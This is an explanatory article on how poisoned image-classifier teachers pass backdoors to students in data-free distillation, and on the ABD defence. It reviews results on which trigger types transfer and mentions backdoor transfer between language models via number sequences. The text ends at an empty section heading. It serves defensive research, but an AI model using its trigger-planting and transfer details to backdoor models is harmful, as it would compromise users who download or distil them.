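# Keeping a teacher model's backdoor out of a distilled student: channel shuffling, trigger synthesis and unlearning

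## Distillation, backdoors and training without the original data

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, so it can run on hardware too small for the teacher, such as a sensor. Distilling a teacher that a stranger trained is risky because the teacher may contain a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it output a class chosen by an attacker (the target class) whenever a particular pattern (the trigger) appears in the input. On ordinary inputs, a backdoored model works normally. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* that a student can acquire its teacher's backdoor even when no training input contains the trigger, and they proposed a defence called Anti-Backdoor Data-Free Knowledge Distillation (ABD).

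### What distillation asks of the student

An image classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained students on a teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than a plain label. For a photograph labelled "cat", a teacher might give cat 0.90, dog 0.09 and truck 0.01, and the student can learn from the last two numbers that cats look more like dogs than like trucks. Dividing the logits by a "temperature" above one before the softmax flattens the distribution and makes such differences easier to learn from.

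The student's training objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[D_{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x|\theta))\big], \qquad D_{KL}(T\,\|\,S)=\sum_{c} T_c \log\frac{T_c}{S_c}.$$

Here T(x) and S(x|θ) are the class probabilities that the teacher and student assign to input x, θ is the student's weights, c runs over the classes, and P is the source of the inputs. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. If the student gives the cat photograph 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the divergence from the teacher's 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). Training adjusts θ to make the average divergence over inputs from P as small as possible.

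This formula doesn't include the correct answer. Hinton and his co-authors found that adding a small term that rewards the true label helps, but that term needs labelled data. Without it, the student is trained only to match the teacher's outputs, including its mistakes. The loss also compares the two models only on inputs drawn from P, so the result depends heavily on where those inputs come from.

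### Where the inputs come from when the data is missing

The obvious choice for P is the teacher's training data, but developers often release a model without it. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, give four reasons. The data may be private, like the four million confidential user images used to train Facebook's DeepFace network. It may be commercial property, or too large to share (their example is a set of 300 million images). Or it may no longer exist, as when a model learned from a simulated environment that nobody kept. Collecting a similar dataset is also difficult, because the data that owners withhold, such as medical scans, tends to be the hardest for outsiders to imitate.

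Data-free distillation replaces the missing images with surrogate data. Hong and colleagues tested ABD on three such methods, which differ in how much they use the teacher to make the inputs.

Micaelli and Storkey's own method, ZSKT, trains a third network, a generator, to turn random noise into images. In each round, the generator takes one training step to increase the KL divergence between teacher and student on its images, and the student then takes ten steps to reduce the divergence on those same images. Training therefore keeps shifting to images on which the student does not yet match the teacher. When the teacher and student have similar structures, an extra loss term aligns the regions of the image to which their inner layers respond. Removing this term lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

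The generator's images resemble coarse textures early in training, and after about a tenth of the run most are high-frequency patterns that mean little to a person. Micaelli and Storkey give two reasons to think a student can still learn to recognise real objects from them. In a preliminary experiment on handwritten digits, a simple student reached 90% accuracy after learning to match its teacher using only random noise as input. They also cite earlier work showing that patterns meaningless to humans can carry much of what a classifier uses. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Micaelli and Storkey's student reached 83.7% accuracy, against 91.0% for the same network trained on the real images with labels.

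CMI, which Fang, Song and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, puts more effort into making the images realistic and varied. It builds a bank of synthetic pictures one batch at a time. For each batch it starts a fresh generator from scratch and optimises both the generator and its noise input against several criteria at once:

- The images should produce the same statistics inside the teacher as real data did. This is possible because many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which, as Yin and colleagues (2020) observed in *Dreaming to Distill*, store running means and variances of the activations from training.
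- The teacher should assign each image confidently to some class (the "class prior").
- Teacher and student should disagree about the image, as in ZSKT. Fang and colleagues refine this by counting the disagreement only where both models still pick the same top class, which favours images near a decision boundary over outliers.
- Each image should be easy to tell apart from the others in the batch and from those already in the bank. A small additional network learns to match a crop of an image to its own full version and to separate it from the rest.

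The last criterion, the contrastive one that gives the method its name, is meant to stop the generator from producing the same picture repeatedly. Fang and colleagues report 90.0% with the same pair of networks for which ZSKT reached 83.7%. The criteria conflict with each other, though. Shin and Choi (2024), in *Teacher as a Lenient Expert*, found that the class prior tends to make the images less diverse, while the disagreement term can produce images that belong to no class.

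The third method, from *The Augmented Image Prior* (Asano and Saeed, 2021), makes many thousands of patches from a single large photograph by cropping, rotating, shearing and changing the colours, instead of generating data. The student matches the teacher on these patches using the KL loss alone, since a patch of a street scene has no correct label among the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Hong and colleagues call this out-of-distribution (OOD) distillation because the patches come from outside the original data's distribution. In one teacher-student pairing, the student reached 93.3% on CIFAR-10, against 95.0% when it learned from the full real training set. The choice of image matters a good deal. A dense picture of animals gave the 93.3% result, while an image of pure random noise gave 69.3%.

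ZSKT and CMI shape their images by following gradients through the teacher. This matters for a defence because a poisoned teacher can then influence the student's training images. In OOD distillation, the patches are created before the teacher is used, and the teacher supplies only the probabilities.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described the practical opening for such an attack. Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model and adapt it. Whoever does the training can add a second task to the first. In Hong and colleagues' notation the attacker minimises

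$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(T(x),y)+L(T(x+\delta),t)\big],$$

where D is the clean training data, y is the correct label, δ is the trigger, t is the target class and L is the cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to the desired class. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second rewards the answer t whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the picture shows. Nobody has to edit the network's weights by hand. Hong and colleagues trained their poisoned teachers on ordinary datasets in which 10% of the samples carried a backdoor.

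The ten poisoned CIFAR-10 teachers in their main comparison classified between 90.5% and 93.9% of clean test images correctly, compared with the 94.0% that Micaelli and Storkey report for an unpoisoned network of the same design. A buyer who checked only accuracy would have little reason to reject most of these models.

The ten attacks use different triggers, and the differences matter later, because some triggers pass to a student much more easily than others.

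| Family | Name in Hong and colleagues' tests | What it does to a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | BadNets (grid), BadNets (sq), Trojan 3x3, Trojan 8x8 | Covers a small area with a fixed pattern; BadNets uses a corner |
| Watermark | Trojan WM | Spreads a fixed mark, rather like random noise, over the picture |
| Blended image | Blend | Mixes a second image faintly into the whole picture |
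| Sinusoidal signal | Sig | Adds a regular wave of lighter and darker bands |
| Near-invisible noise | ℓ2-invisible, ℓ0-invisible | Changes pixels too slightly (ℓ2) or too few of them (ℓ0) for a viewer to notice easily |
| Clean-label | CL | Adds a trigger to training images that already belong to the target class |

Unlike the others, the clean-label attack is named for how the attacker poisons the training set, not for what the trigger looks like. In most of the other attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to, say, a picture of a dog and relabels it "airplane", so a careful person checking the data could catch the false label. A clean-label attacker puts the trigger only on real airplanes, after distorting them slightly to make their natural features harder to learn, so that the model relies on the trigger. The sinusoidal attack is also designed to work without false labels.

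### Counting successes

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that a model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. A good defence lowers ASR while keeping clean accuracy high.

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 in each class. If a student labels 7,800 of them correctly, its clean accuracy is 78%. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), the tester sets aside the 1,000 images that belong to the target class, adds the trigger to the other 9,000, and counts how many the student assigns to the target class. If the count is 8,100, the ASR is 90%.

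An ASR of a few percent is compatible with having no backdoor, because even a clean model misclassifies some images as the target class. The student in the example gets 22% of clean images wrong, and if those errors are spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, about 2.4% of images land in the target class by accident.

Testers can run this count only because they know the trigger. Someone who downloads a teacher knows neither the trigger nor the target class and has no way to guess them. Even a CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, so trying a few thousand random patterns and seeing nothing odd would prove very little. Every ASR in this literature comes from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves or got the trigger from whoever did.

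A user without labelled test images cannot measure clean accuracy either, so they cannot use it to detect cases where data-free distillation fails badly. Shin and Choi trained two teachers on handwritten digits in the same way and to nearly the same accuracy. One existing data-free method worked with the first teacher, but with the second it produced a student with 10% accuracy, which is what a model scores by giving the same answer for every digit.

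### What the attacker and the defender each have

In Hong and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls only the teacher. The attacker trains a poisoned model and either publishes it or sends it directly to the victim, as can happen in federated learning, where several parties build a model together by exchanging models or updates instead of data. The victim then chooses the distillation method, surrogate data and student design.

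The user, who is also the defender, holds the teacher's weights and can therefore run the teacher on any input, compute gradients through it and alter copies of it. ABD requires this access, which a web interface would not provide. But the defender has none of the original training data, no other clean images of the same kind, and no information about the trigger or even whether one exists.

Without the original training data, most of the familiar remedies can't be used. Hong and colleagues exclude three recent defences because each needs a clean dataset. Neural attention distillation repairs a poisoned model guided by a copy fine-tuned on clean images. Adversarial unlearning searches for trigger-like patterns on clean images and trains the model to ignore them. A third approach concentrates the backdoor in one small part of the network and then replaces that part. Methods that screen a training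 set for poisoned samples can't be used either, because the attacker has kept the training set.

The assumption is demanding and does not hold for every user. Someone who can collect trustworthy images of the right kind may use those for distillation instead. Hong and colleagues include this easier case as a comparison, distilling students on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images.

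## How a student inherits a backdoor from inputs that contain no trigger

Hong and colleagues found that a student distilled on clean images from the original distribution does not inherit the teacher's backdoor, but a student distilled on surrogate data often does. In principle, neither should inherit it. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs on the training inputs, so if no input contains the trigger, the student should never see the response that the attacker planted. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) relied on this reasoning to propose distillation as a way to clean a suspect model.

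### Ten poisoned teachers and four sources of inputs

All ten poisoned teachers were WideResNet-16-2 networks, which have 16 layers and a width factor of 2. The students in the published tables have the same depth and half the width. Hong and colleagues distilled each teacher in four ways and trained each student until it converged, which took 170 epochs (rounds of training) with 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, 400 with ZSKT, 200 with CMI and 500 with OOD patches.

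No student trained on clean images acquired a working backdoor. Each of the three data-free methods passed on between three and eight of the ten backdoors at an ASR above 90%. For three of the triggers, the paper gives exact figures for more than one data-free method:

| Trigger | ASR with clean images | ASR with ZSKT | ASR with CMI | ASR with OOD patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan WM | 11.1% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
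| BadNets (grid) | 4.3% | 96.9% | – | 99.6% |
| BadNets (sq) | 9.1% | 37.8% | 95.9% | – |

The students trained on clean images still had nonzero ASRs. The Trojan WM student's ASR was 11.1%, which is too low to be of much use to an attacker but higher than the 2.5% or so that accidental errors would produce at its clean accuracy of 77.5%. The watermark itself may explain part of the gap, because a mark across the whole image makes the image harder to classify.

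Learning less from the teacher overall does not seem to explain why the clean-image students did not inherit the backdoor. In the BadNets (grid) results, the clean-image student was more accurate than the ZSKT student (74.6% against 71.9%), yet its ASR was much lower (4.3% against 96.9%).

The count of "three to eight" depends somewhat on the 90% cutoff. In another table in the same paper, the undefended ZSKT student of the BadNets (grid) teacher has an ASR of 87.8% instead of 96.9%, so a different set of runs can move a trigger across that cutoff. The gap between clean and surrogate data is far larger than this variation.

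### Traffic signs, faces and a deeper teacher

Hong and colleagues repeated the ZSKT experiment on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, and every attack they tried passed to the student. With BadNets (grid), the student reached an ASR of 99.5% at 87.0% clean accuracy. They suggest that photographs of the same sign vary little, because the camera angle is nearly constant, and that such simple images leave more of the network's capacity for trigger features. Both suggestions are plausible, but some of the difference between the datasets may come from changes to the method. For GTSRB, they also dropped ZSKT's extra term for aligning the networks' inner layers and set the temperature to 0.5, which sharpens the output probabilities.

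One further test used PubFig, a dataset of public figures' faces, with a larger teacher (ResNet-34) and student (ResNet-18). After 10,000 epochs, the student had 87.1% clean accuracy, and the Trojan watermark had an attack success rate of 88.6%. The test covered only one trigger, but it shows that the effect is not limited to very small networks.

A deeper teacher passed on less of its backdoor. When a 40-layer WideResNet replaced the 16-layer one on CIFAR-10, the ASR of BadNets (grid) in the ZSKT student fell from 96.9% to 4.6%, while the student's clean accuracy rose from 71.9% to 84.2%. A student can therefore learn more of the ordinary task and less of the backdoor. The ASR of the Trojan watermark fell to 54.5% with a second teacher, which the paper's table labels as the 16-layer network but whose accuracy matches the 40-layer one. Hong and colleagues do not explain why depth should matter.

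### The case for bad inputs

Hong and colleagues propose two causes. The first applies to ZSKT and CMI, which both favour images on which the teacher and student disagree. The researchers argue that adding the trigger to an image is a good way to produce such disagreement.

Take an image x₀ that the teacher does not assign to the target class t, and let δₜ be the trigger. Suppose the student begins without the backdoor, so that adding the trigger leaves its output unchanged: S(x₀ + δₜ) = S(x₀). Then

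$$D_{KL}(T(x_0+\delta_t)\,\|\,S(x_0+\delta_t)) = D_{KL}(T(x_0+\delta_t)\,\|\,S(x_0)) \;\ge\; D_{KL}(T(x_0)\,\|\,S(x_0)).$$

Adding the trigger changes the teacher's output but not the student's, so the divergence between them grows. In the earlier example of the cat photograph, the divergence was about 0.23. If a trigger for "truck" changes the teacher's output to cat 0.01, dog 0.01 and truck 0.98 while the student's stays at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the divergence rises to about 2.16, more than nine times as much. A generator trained to increase disagreement may therefore start producing images that contain something like the trigger. The student then trains on those images and learns the teacher's response to them.

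Some of the argument's premises are less certain than others. A newly initialised student begins without the backdoor, at least in the sense that the trigger has no special effect on it, but not every distillation method uses a newly initialised student. *DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023), for example, starts the student from a copy of the teacher's weights, so the student has the backdoor from the first step.

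The inequality fails if the student already mistakes x₀ for the target class, because the trigger then brings the teacher's output closer to the student's. The difference between the two divergences can also be small at the very start of training, when a student may give every class roughly the same probability. The divergence then depends only on how confident the teacher is. If the student in the example gave one third to each class, the divergence would be 0.74 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. The trigger raises the divergence by a large amount only once the student has learned enough of the ordinary classes to agree with the teacher on clean images.

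The derivation also treats the trigger as a small, bounded change to an existing image, whereas the generators can change every pixel by any amount. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that there is no such bound in practice and suggest that a small learning rate may have a similar effect. They conclude only that the search has a greater than zero probability of ending near the real trigger. Other images can also cause large disagreement, including ordinary ones near the boundary between two classes, and the derivation doesn't establish how often the generator will converge on a trigger instead.

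Work on detecting backdoors makes the premise more believable. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) started from images of random noise and altered them to maximise the activity of a network's neurons. In backdoored networks this revealed the trigger's pattern, while in clean networks the changes looked like noise. Gradients through a poisoned model can therefore lead to its trigger without real data, but not always easily. *Quarantine* (2022) reports that a trigger recovered from noise images alone had an ASR of 48.0% when the search used the full network, and 99.6% when it used a sparse subnetwork, one with most of the connections removed. These searches were designed to find triggers, whereas a distillation generator has a different objective and might find them less often.

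Poisoned inputs can also give the student a backdoor when the teacher has none. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) kept the teacher clean and added images containing a trigger to the distillation data. These images had been altered so that the clean teacher already assigned them to the attacker's class, and the student learned to associate the trigger with that class.

The most direct evidence comes from ABD. Hong and colleagues use a score to separate triggered images from clean ones, and some synthetic images scored in the same range as the triggered ones. When they used the score to suppress such images during ZSKT and changed nothing else, the ASR of BadNets (grid) dropped from 87.8% to 0.3%, which is good evidence that these images passed this backdoor to the student. The ASR of the Trojan watermark dropped only from 93.9% to 57.0%, so either the score missed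 many of the relevant images or that backdoor also reaches the student in another way.

Yan and colleagues explain the same outcome differently. They argue that the generator keeps producing images on which the two models still disagree, until the student matches the teacher on every possible input and so inherits the backdoor. If training got that far, however, every trigger would transfer. With ZSKT on CIFAR-10, only three of the ten triggers had an ASR above 90%, and two were below 1%. The student evidently matches the teacher in only some regions of the input space, so which images the generator produces still affects whether a backdoor transfers.

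### The case for bad supervision

In OOD distillation, a poisoned teacher cannot influence the images. Yet with OOD patches, the Trojan watermark reached an ASR of 100% and BadNets (grid) reached 99.6%. Hong and colleagues conclude that the poisoned teacher's supervision is essential for passing on a backdoor but the trigger is not, since the probabilities the teacher returns for trigger-free images can carry the backdoor to the student.

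The experiment shows that a student can inherit a backdoor even if the teacher takes no part in making the images. But the students trained on clean images learned from the same poisoned teachers, with the same loss, and did not acquire the backdoors. Supervision from a poisoned teacher is therefore not enough, and the inputs must also elicit the behaviour that the attacker added.

A patch can pass on the backdoor without containing the exact trigger. If a grainy piece of a street scene slightly resembles the Trojan watermark, the teacher may raise the probability of the target class a little. One such patch would hardly matter, but thousands could teach the student to associate this kind of grain with the target class, and the real watermark would then produce the full effect. Hong and colleagues point out that the watermark looks like random noise and that cropping and altering an image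 can produce similar patterns by chance. The way they prepared the patches might also have helped patch-shaped triggers carry over to the student. They started from 10,000 ready-made patches and applied CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another, so the training images contained many abrupt local inserts.

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) gives the stricter condition that a student learning from a clean dataset inherits a backdoor only if the trigger occurs naturally in that data. Attackers can exploit this by choosing triggers that do. The OOD result fits this condition only if a loose resemblance to the trigger counts as an occurrence, since street scenes are unlikely to contain an exact BadNets grid in the corner.

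The experiments by Pang and colleagues are a useful check, because they held the teachers fixed and changed the images. They distilled backdoored ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, using six attacks and averaging over 14 models for each. With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the average ASR fell from 97.2% to 3.7%. Images from other datasets also removed most backdoors, but there were two large exceptions:

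| Trigger | ASR with CIFAR-10 images | ASR with traffic signs | ASR with Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended (faint random noise) | 4.9% | 6.7% | 61.8% |
| WaNet (a slight warping of the picture) | 9.9% | 83.9% | 7.6% |

The noise trigger survived distillation on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs of everyday things, but not on traffic signs, while the warping trigger did the reverse. If the teacher's outputs carried the backdoor regardless of the input, changing the images should not reverse the result. Pang and colleagues suspect that some photographs collected from the internet contain light noise similar to the trigger, and that the simple circles and triangles of traffic signs bring out the response to warping. They also found that adding more Tiny-ImageNet images raised the ASR of the Blended and WaNet attacks, as one would expect if a fraction of the images resembled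 the trigger. But the ASR does not depend on the number of images alone, since a larger and more varied set, with 20,000 images from 1,000 classes, cut Blended's ASR to 11.9%.

Pang and colleagues also trained some students only on the teacher's top class for each image. On Tiny-ImageNet, the Blended attack then had an ASR of 69.5%, slightly higher than when students learned from the full set of probabilities, the "soft labels" in which Hong and colleagues describe backdoor knowledge. Most of the damaging information seems to lie in the class the teacher assigns to each image, so a defender would gain little by discarding the finer probabilities.

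The student in this method keeps about 80% of the teacher's weights and starts the rest at random, so part of what looks like transfer may be a backdoor that training did not erase. This does not explain the differences between datasets, because the starting procedure was the same for each, but it makes the absolute figures hard to compare with those of Hong and colleagues. BadNets had an ASR of 3% to 11% after distillation on images from other datasets, against 99.6% for BadNets (grid) with patches from one photograph. The networks, triggers, images and length of training all differ, and the published results do not show which difference matters most.

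A teacher's outputs can carry a trait through inputs with no meaningful connection to it in one known situation, when the teacher and student start with the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes a small experiment on handwritten digits in which this happened. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that language models can pass on a backdoor through number sequences. Shared starting weights cannot explain the results on WideResNets, though, because those teachers and students have different widths. A better explanation for those students is that some of the inputs resemble the trigger.

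### A direct test of whether surrogate images look poisoned

Hong and colleagues suggested how such resemblance could arise. A teacher usually gives confident outputs for clean images from its own training distribution, which lie well inside the region of some class. Synthetic and OOD images tend to get less confident outputs and fall between those regions. If the backdoor also occupies part of the space between them, surrogate images may activate it where clean images do not.

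To test this, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell from a teacher's logits whether an image was poisoned. They trained it on the logits for 10,000 clean test images and 9,000 images with the trigger added. They then applied it to the teacher's logits for surrogate images and called the share it labelled as poisoned the plausible poison ratio. They compared this ratio for the Trojan watermark, which passes to the student under all three data-free methods, and the ℓ0-invisible trigger, which does not.

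For OOD patches, the ratio was three to four times as high for the watermark as for the ℓ0 trigger. The patches thus produced poisoned-looking outputs more often for the backdoor that transfers, as expected if the explanation is correct. For synthetic images, the results were too unclear to support the same conclusion, and Hong and colleagues left the question open.

The OOD result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. It compares only two triggers, in two different teachers, and many other differences between them could affect the ratio. The classifier was also trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and their triggered copies, then applied to patches unlike anything in its training data. It may have labeled some patches "poisoned" only because the teacher responded to them much as it does to ordinary images of the target class.

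The unclear result for synthetic images matters more, because the bad-input argument is about those images, but it does not refute the argument. Once a student has learned the teacher's response to a trigger-like image, the two no longer disagree on it and the generator shifts to producing other images. A sample from one stage of training could therefore miss the images that taught the student the backdoor. This is only a guess about why the test might have failed, and the main evidence for bad inputs in ZSKT is still what happens when ABD suppresses them.

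### Why some triggers fail to pass

On CIFAR-10, all ten backdoors worked at least 94% of the time in the teacher, but their success rates varied widely in the student distilled with ZSKT. BadNets (grid), Trojan 3x3 and Trojan WM all exceeded 90%. Blend reached 74.4%, Trojan 8x8 57.2% and BadNets (sq) 37.8%. The rates were 17.5% for the clean-label attack, 8.3% for the ℓ0-invisible trigger, 0.3% for the ℓ2-invisible trigger and 0.0% for the sinusoidal signal.

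Hong and colleagues observe that failed attacks tend to use triggers spread across the picture instead of concentrated in one place, as in the sinusoidal, clean-label and ℓ2-invisible attacks. They add that the clean-label attack also fails because it depends on distorted training images that exploit sharp boundaries between classes, while a student trained on the teacher's graded probabilities learns smoother boundaries.

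This rule of thumb works only moderately well. The Trojan watermark and Blend both cover the whole picture, yet the watermark transfers at 93.9% and Blend transfers better than two of the small patches. The ℓ0-invisible trigger, which changes only a few pixels, hardly transfers. Resistance is also not a fixed property of a trigger, since the sinusoidal signal and the other triggers that had failed to transfer all passed to the student on traffic signs. BadNets (sq) went from 37.8% with ZSKT to 95.9% with CMI, but the paper lists slightly different teacher scores for the two tests, so they may have used different teachers.

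A better predictor may be how closely the surrogate data can resemble the trigger. Hong and colleagues use this resemblance to explain why the noise-like watermark transfers so readily through OOD patches. The explanation plausibly extends to ZSKT, whose images are mostly high-frequency patterns for much of training, and it is consistent with the noise trigger surviving on Tiny-ImageNet photographs. A regular wave of light and dark bands might be rarer in such images. But nobody has measured this resemblance across all ten triggers, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

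The resistance barely lowers accuracy. The ZSKT students that did not inherit the sinusoidal and ℓ2-invisible backdoors classified 77.9% and 82.0% of clean images correctly, within the range of the students that did inherit a backdoor. But a defender who does not know the trigger cannot rely on this resistance. An attacker chooses the trigger, and can test several on their own students before publishing the teacher whose backdoor transfers best.

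## Shuffling the teacher's channels to find suspicious inputs

The first part of ABD, the Shuffling Vaccine, looks for surrogate images that might carry a backdoor from teacher to student. The defender copies the teacher, shuffles the channels in the copy's last few convolutional layers, and compares the two networks' outputs for each image. If the outputs are almost the same, Hong and colleagues treat the image as suspicious and reduce its influence on distillation.

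### What a shuffle does to a network

A convolutional layer takes in several channels, each a grid of numbers recording how strongly a feature appears at each place in the image. To compute one output channel, the layer filters every incoming channel with its own small set of weights and adds up the results. Training fits each set of weights to its incoming channel, so the weights for a channel that responds to wheels come to reflect what wheels imply about the image. Shuffling produces a copy that keeps all the weights but matches them with the wrong channels, and the copy is not retrained. The wheel channel might then get the weights meant for fur.

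Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced this operation in *Randomized Channel Shuffling* as a way to detect poisoned models. They hypothesised that a network encodes a trigger in only a few channels but uses many to recognise ordinary objects. To test this, they measured how strongly each channel responded to clean and triggered images. In the second-to-last layer of a model with a BadNets backdoor, one channel responded to triggered images more than five times as strongly as any other channel. Responses to clean images were much more even across channels. The same contrast appeared with a clean-label attack and with WaNet, which warps the image. It was clearest in the later layers, so the method shuffles those.

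*Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* supports a weaker version of this hypothesis. In poisoned networks, the values entering certain neurons had significantly different distributions for clean and poisoned data, whichever attack planted the backdoor. So some neurons respond unusually to triggers, but this alone doesn't show that only a few do.

Hong and colleagues extend the hypothesis, arguing that if the backdoor uses only a few channels, shuffling may leave its connection to the target class intact while disrupting many of the features needed to classify a clean image. Shuffling should then change predictions on clean images more often than on triggered ones.

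### The suspicion score

Let T(x) be the teacher's class probabilities for image x and T̃(x) those of the shuffled copy. The score is

$$s(x)=\log D_{KL}(\tilde T(x)\,\|\,T(x)).$$

A low score means that shuffling barely changed the output, which makes the image suspicious.

Suppose the teacher gives a clean image probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for three classes, and the shuffled copy gives 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. The KL divergence is

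$$0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.90}+0.40\ln\frac{0.40}{0.05}+0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.05}\approx 1.04,$$

and its logarithm is about 0.04. Now suppose that for a triggered image the teacher gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the copy gives 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03. The divergence is only about 0.027, so the score is about −3.6.

Hong and colleagues used the score to separate triggered samples from clean ones and got an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.984. This means a randomly chosen triggered sample scores lower than a randomly chosen clean one 98.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They don't name the trigger or the dataset behind this result, so it may not hold for all ten of their attacks. The test also used clean and triggered samples, whereas in distillation the method has to judge synthetic images and patches, which may resemble neither.

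The score measures how much the output changes, not how confident it was to begin with. If the teacher gives an unfamiliar image probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and the copy gives 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, the score is about −8.1. That makes the image look far more suspicious than the triggered image above, although both networks rate the three classes as almost equally likely. Hong and colleagues expect surrogate images to get less confident outputs than real ones, so some low scores may have nothing to do with a backdoor.

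### Why would a trigger survive the shuffle?

In explaining their detector, Cai and colleagues start from the same hypothesis as Hong and colleagues but predict the opposite effect. If a trigger depends on one strong channel, that channel must be paired with the right weights in the next layer. Shuffling will probably break that pairing, and the trigger has no second channel to compensate, whereas a clean image has plenty.

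Both arguments are plausible. Two points favour Cai and colleagues' version. In a layer with 128 channels, a random reordering leaves any given channel in its original position only once in 128 times, and if all the incoming channels are identical, reordering them changes nothing. But a network distinguishes a cat from a truck by the differences between channels, and shuffling scrambles those differences, which favours Hong and colleagues' version.

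Cai and colleagues' detector is for a user who has a labelled training set that may be poisoned and a model trained on it. The detector sorts the images by label and shuffles the channels in progressively more of the last layers, up to four. For each image it measures how far the output of the final convolutional layer moves, and for each class it computes the standard deviation of these movements. A class whose curve of standard deviations stands out from the others is the suspected target. When an attacker has added a trigger to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled them, roughly half of the images under the target label contain the trigger. If shuffling affects the two halves differently, the class may stand out whichever half it affects more, so the detector's success doesn't show which half that is.

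Another of their experiments is closer to what ABD needs. They retrained poisoned models for five epochs on a tenth of the training data, changing the channel order at every step. Clean accuracy collapsed and the backdoors survived:

| Attack and network (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy before and after | ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, ResNet-20 | 91.4% → 16.2% | 100% → 100% |
| BadNets, AlexNet | 85.7% → 45.4% | 99.9% → 95.4% |
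| Clean-label, ResNet-20 | 83.3% → 14.4% | 90.1% → 99.2% |
| WaNet, ResNet-18 | 93.1% → 10.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% |

These results show that a trigger is much easier to learn than ordinary objects when the channels are shuffled repeatedly. ABD makes its copies by shuffling the teacher's channels once, without retraining, which these experiments didn't test. The AUC of 0.984 is more relevant evidence that an existing backdoor survives such a shuffle.

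Triggered images may also keep their predictions because the classifier's final layers favor the target class. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) fed random vectors directly into the final layers of poisoned classifiers and found that the responses concentrated on the target class. A related paper, *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), reports one poisoned ResNet-18 with an unusually large bias for the target class, a fixed amount added to that class's logit for every input. Shuffling the convolutional layers would not change this bias, so a shuffled copy might assign most inputs to the target class. A triggered image would then keep its prediction because the teacher had already put it in that class.

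If this were the whole explanation, clean images of the target class would look suspicious too. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, the AUC could then reach only about 0.95, because a tenth of the clean images would be indistinguishable from triggered ones. The reported value is higher, so if Hong and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10, a default answer can account for only part of the effect. Measuring the scores for each class separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

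### Steering the generator and discounting the patches

ZSKT and CMI create their images during distillation, so ABD can influence what they create. To the disagreement between teacher and student that the generator already maximises, Hong and colleagues add a second term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[D_{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x))+\alpha\,\phi(x)\,D_{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,\tilde T(x))\big].$$

Here α sets the strength of the defence, and φ(x) is 1 if the teacher and its shuffled copy predict the same class and 0 otherwise.

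In the first example above, the copy prefers a different class, so φ is 0 and the new term has no effect. In the second, both networks prefer the same class and the divergence is about 0.019 (slightly different from before, because this formula puts the two networks in the opposite order). The generator can increase the total by changing the image so that shuffling alters the output more. Each training step pushes the image in that direction until the copy's top class changes.

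The term discourages shuffle-stable images but doesn't forbid them. A trigger-like image still earns a high reward from the first term if the student hasn't learned the backdoor, and α determines which term has more influence. The generator may also keep the trigger-like pattern and add something that changes the shuffled copy's output. Hong and colleagues use an ensemble of three shuffled copies to allow for the randomness of shuffling. This should also make that workaround harder, since one added pattern would have to work against all three copies. The ensemble requires three extra runs through a teacher-sized network for each batch.

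OOD distillation has no generator to steer, so ABD instead changes how much the student learns from each patch:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\big(1-\phi(x)+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\phi(x)\big)\,D_{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x|\theta))\Big].$$

A patch has its full weight of 1 if shuffling changes its top class, and a weight of 1/α if the top class stays the same. With α set to 10, for example, ten suspicious patches would count as much as one ordinary patch.

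Hong and colleagues considered deleting the suspicious patches and chose to down-weight them instead. Deletion would be simpler, but a smaller training set could lead the student to overfit, and they wanted a more gradual trade-off between accuracy and security. Deletion would also discard every patch flagged by chance. A shuffled copy that guessed at random among ten classes would still agree with the teacher on about a tenth of the patches. The drawback of down-weighting is that the student still learns something from the suspicious patches.

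### Choosing a shuffle that works

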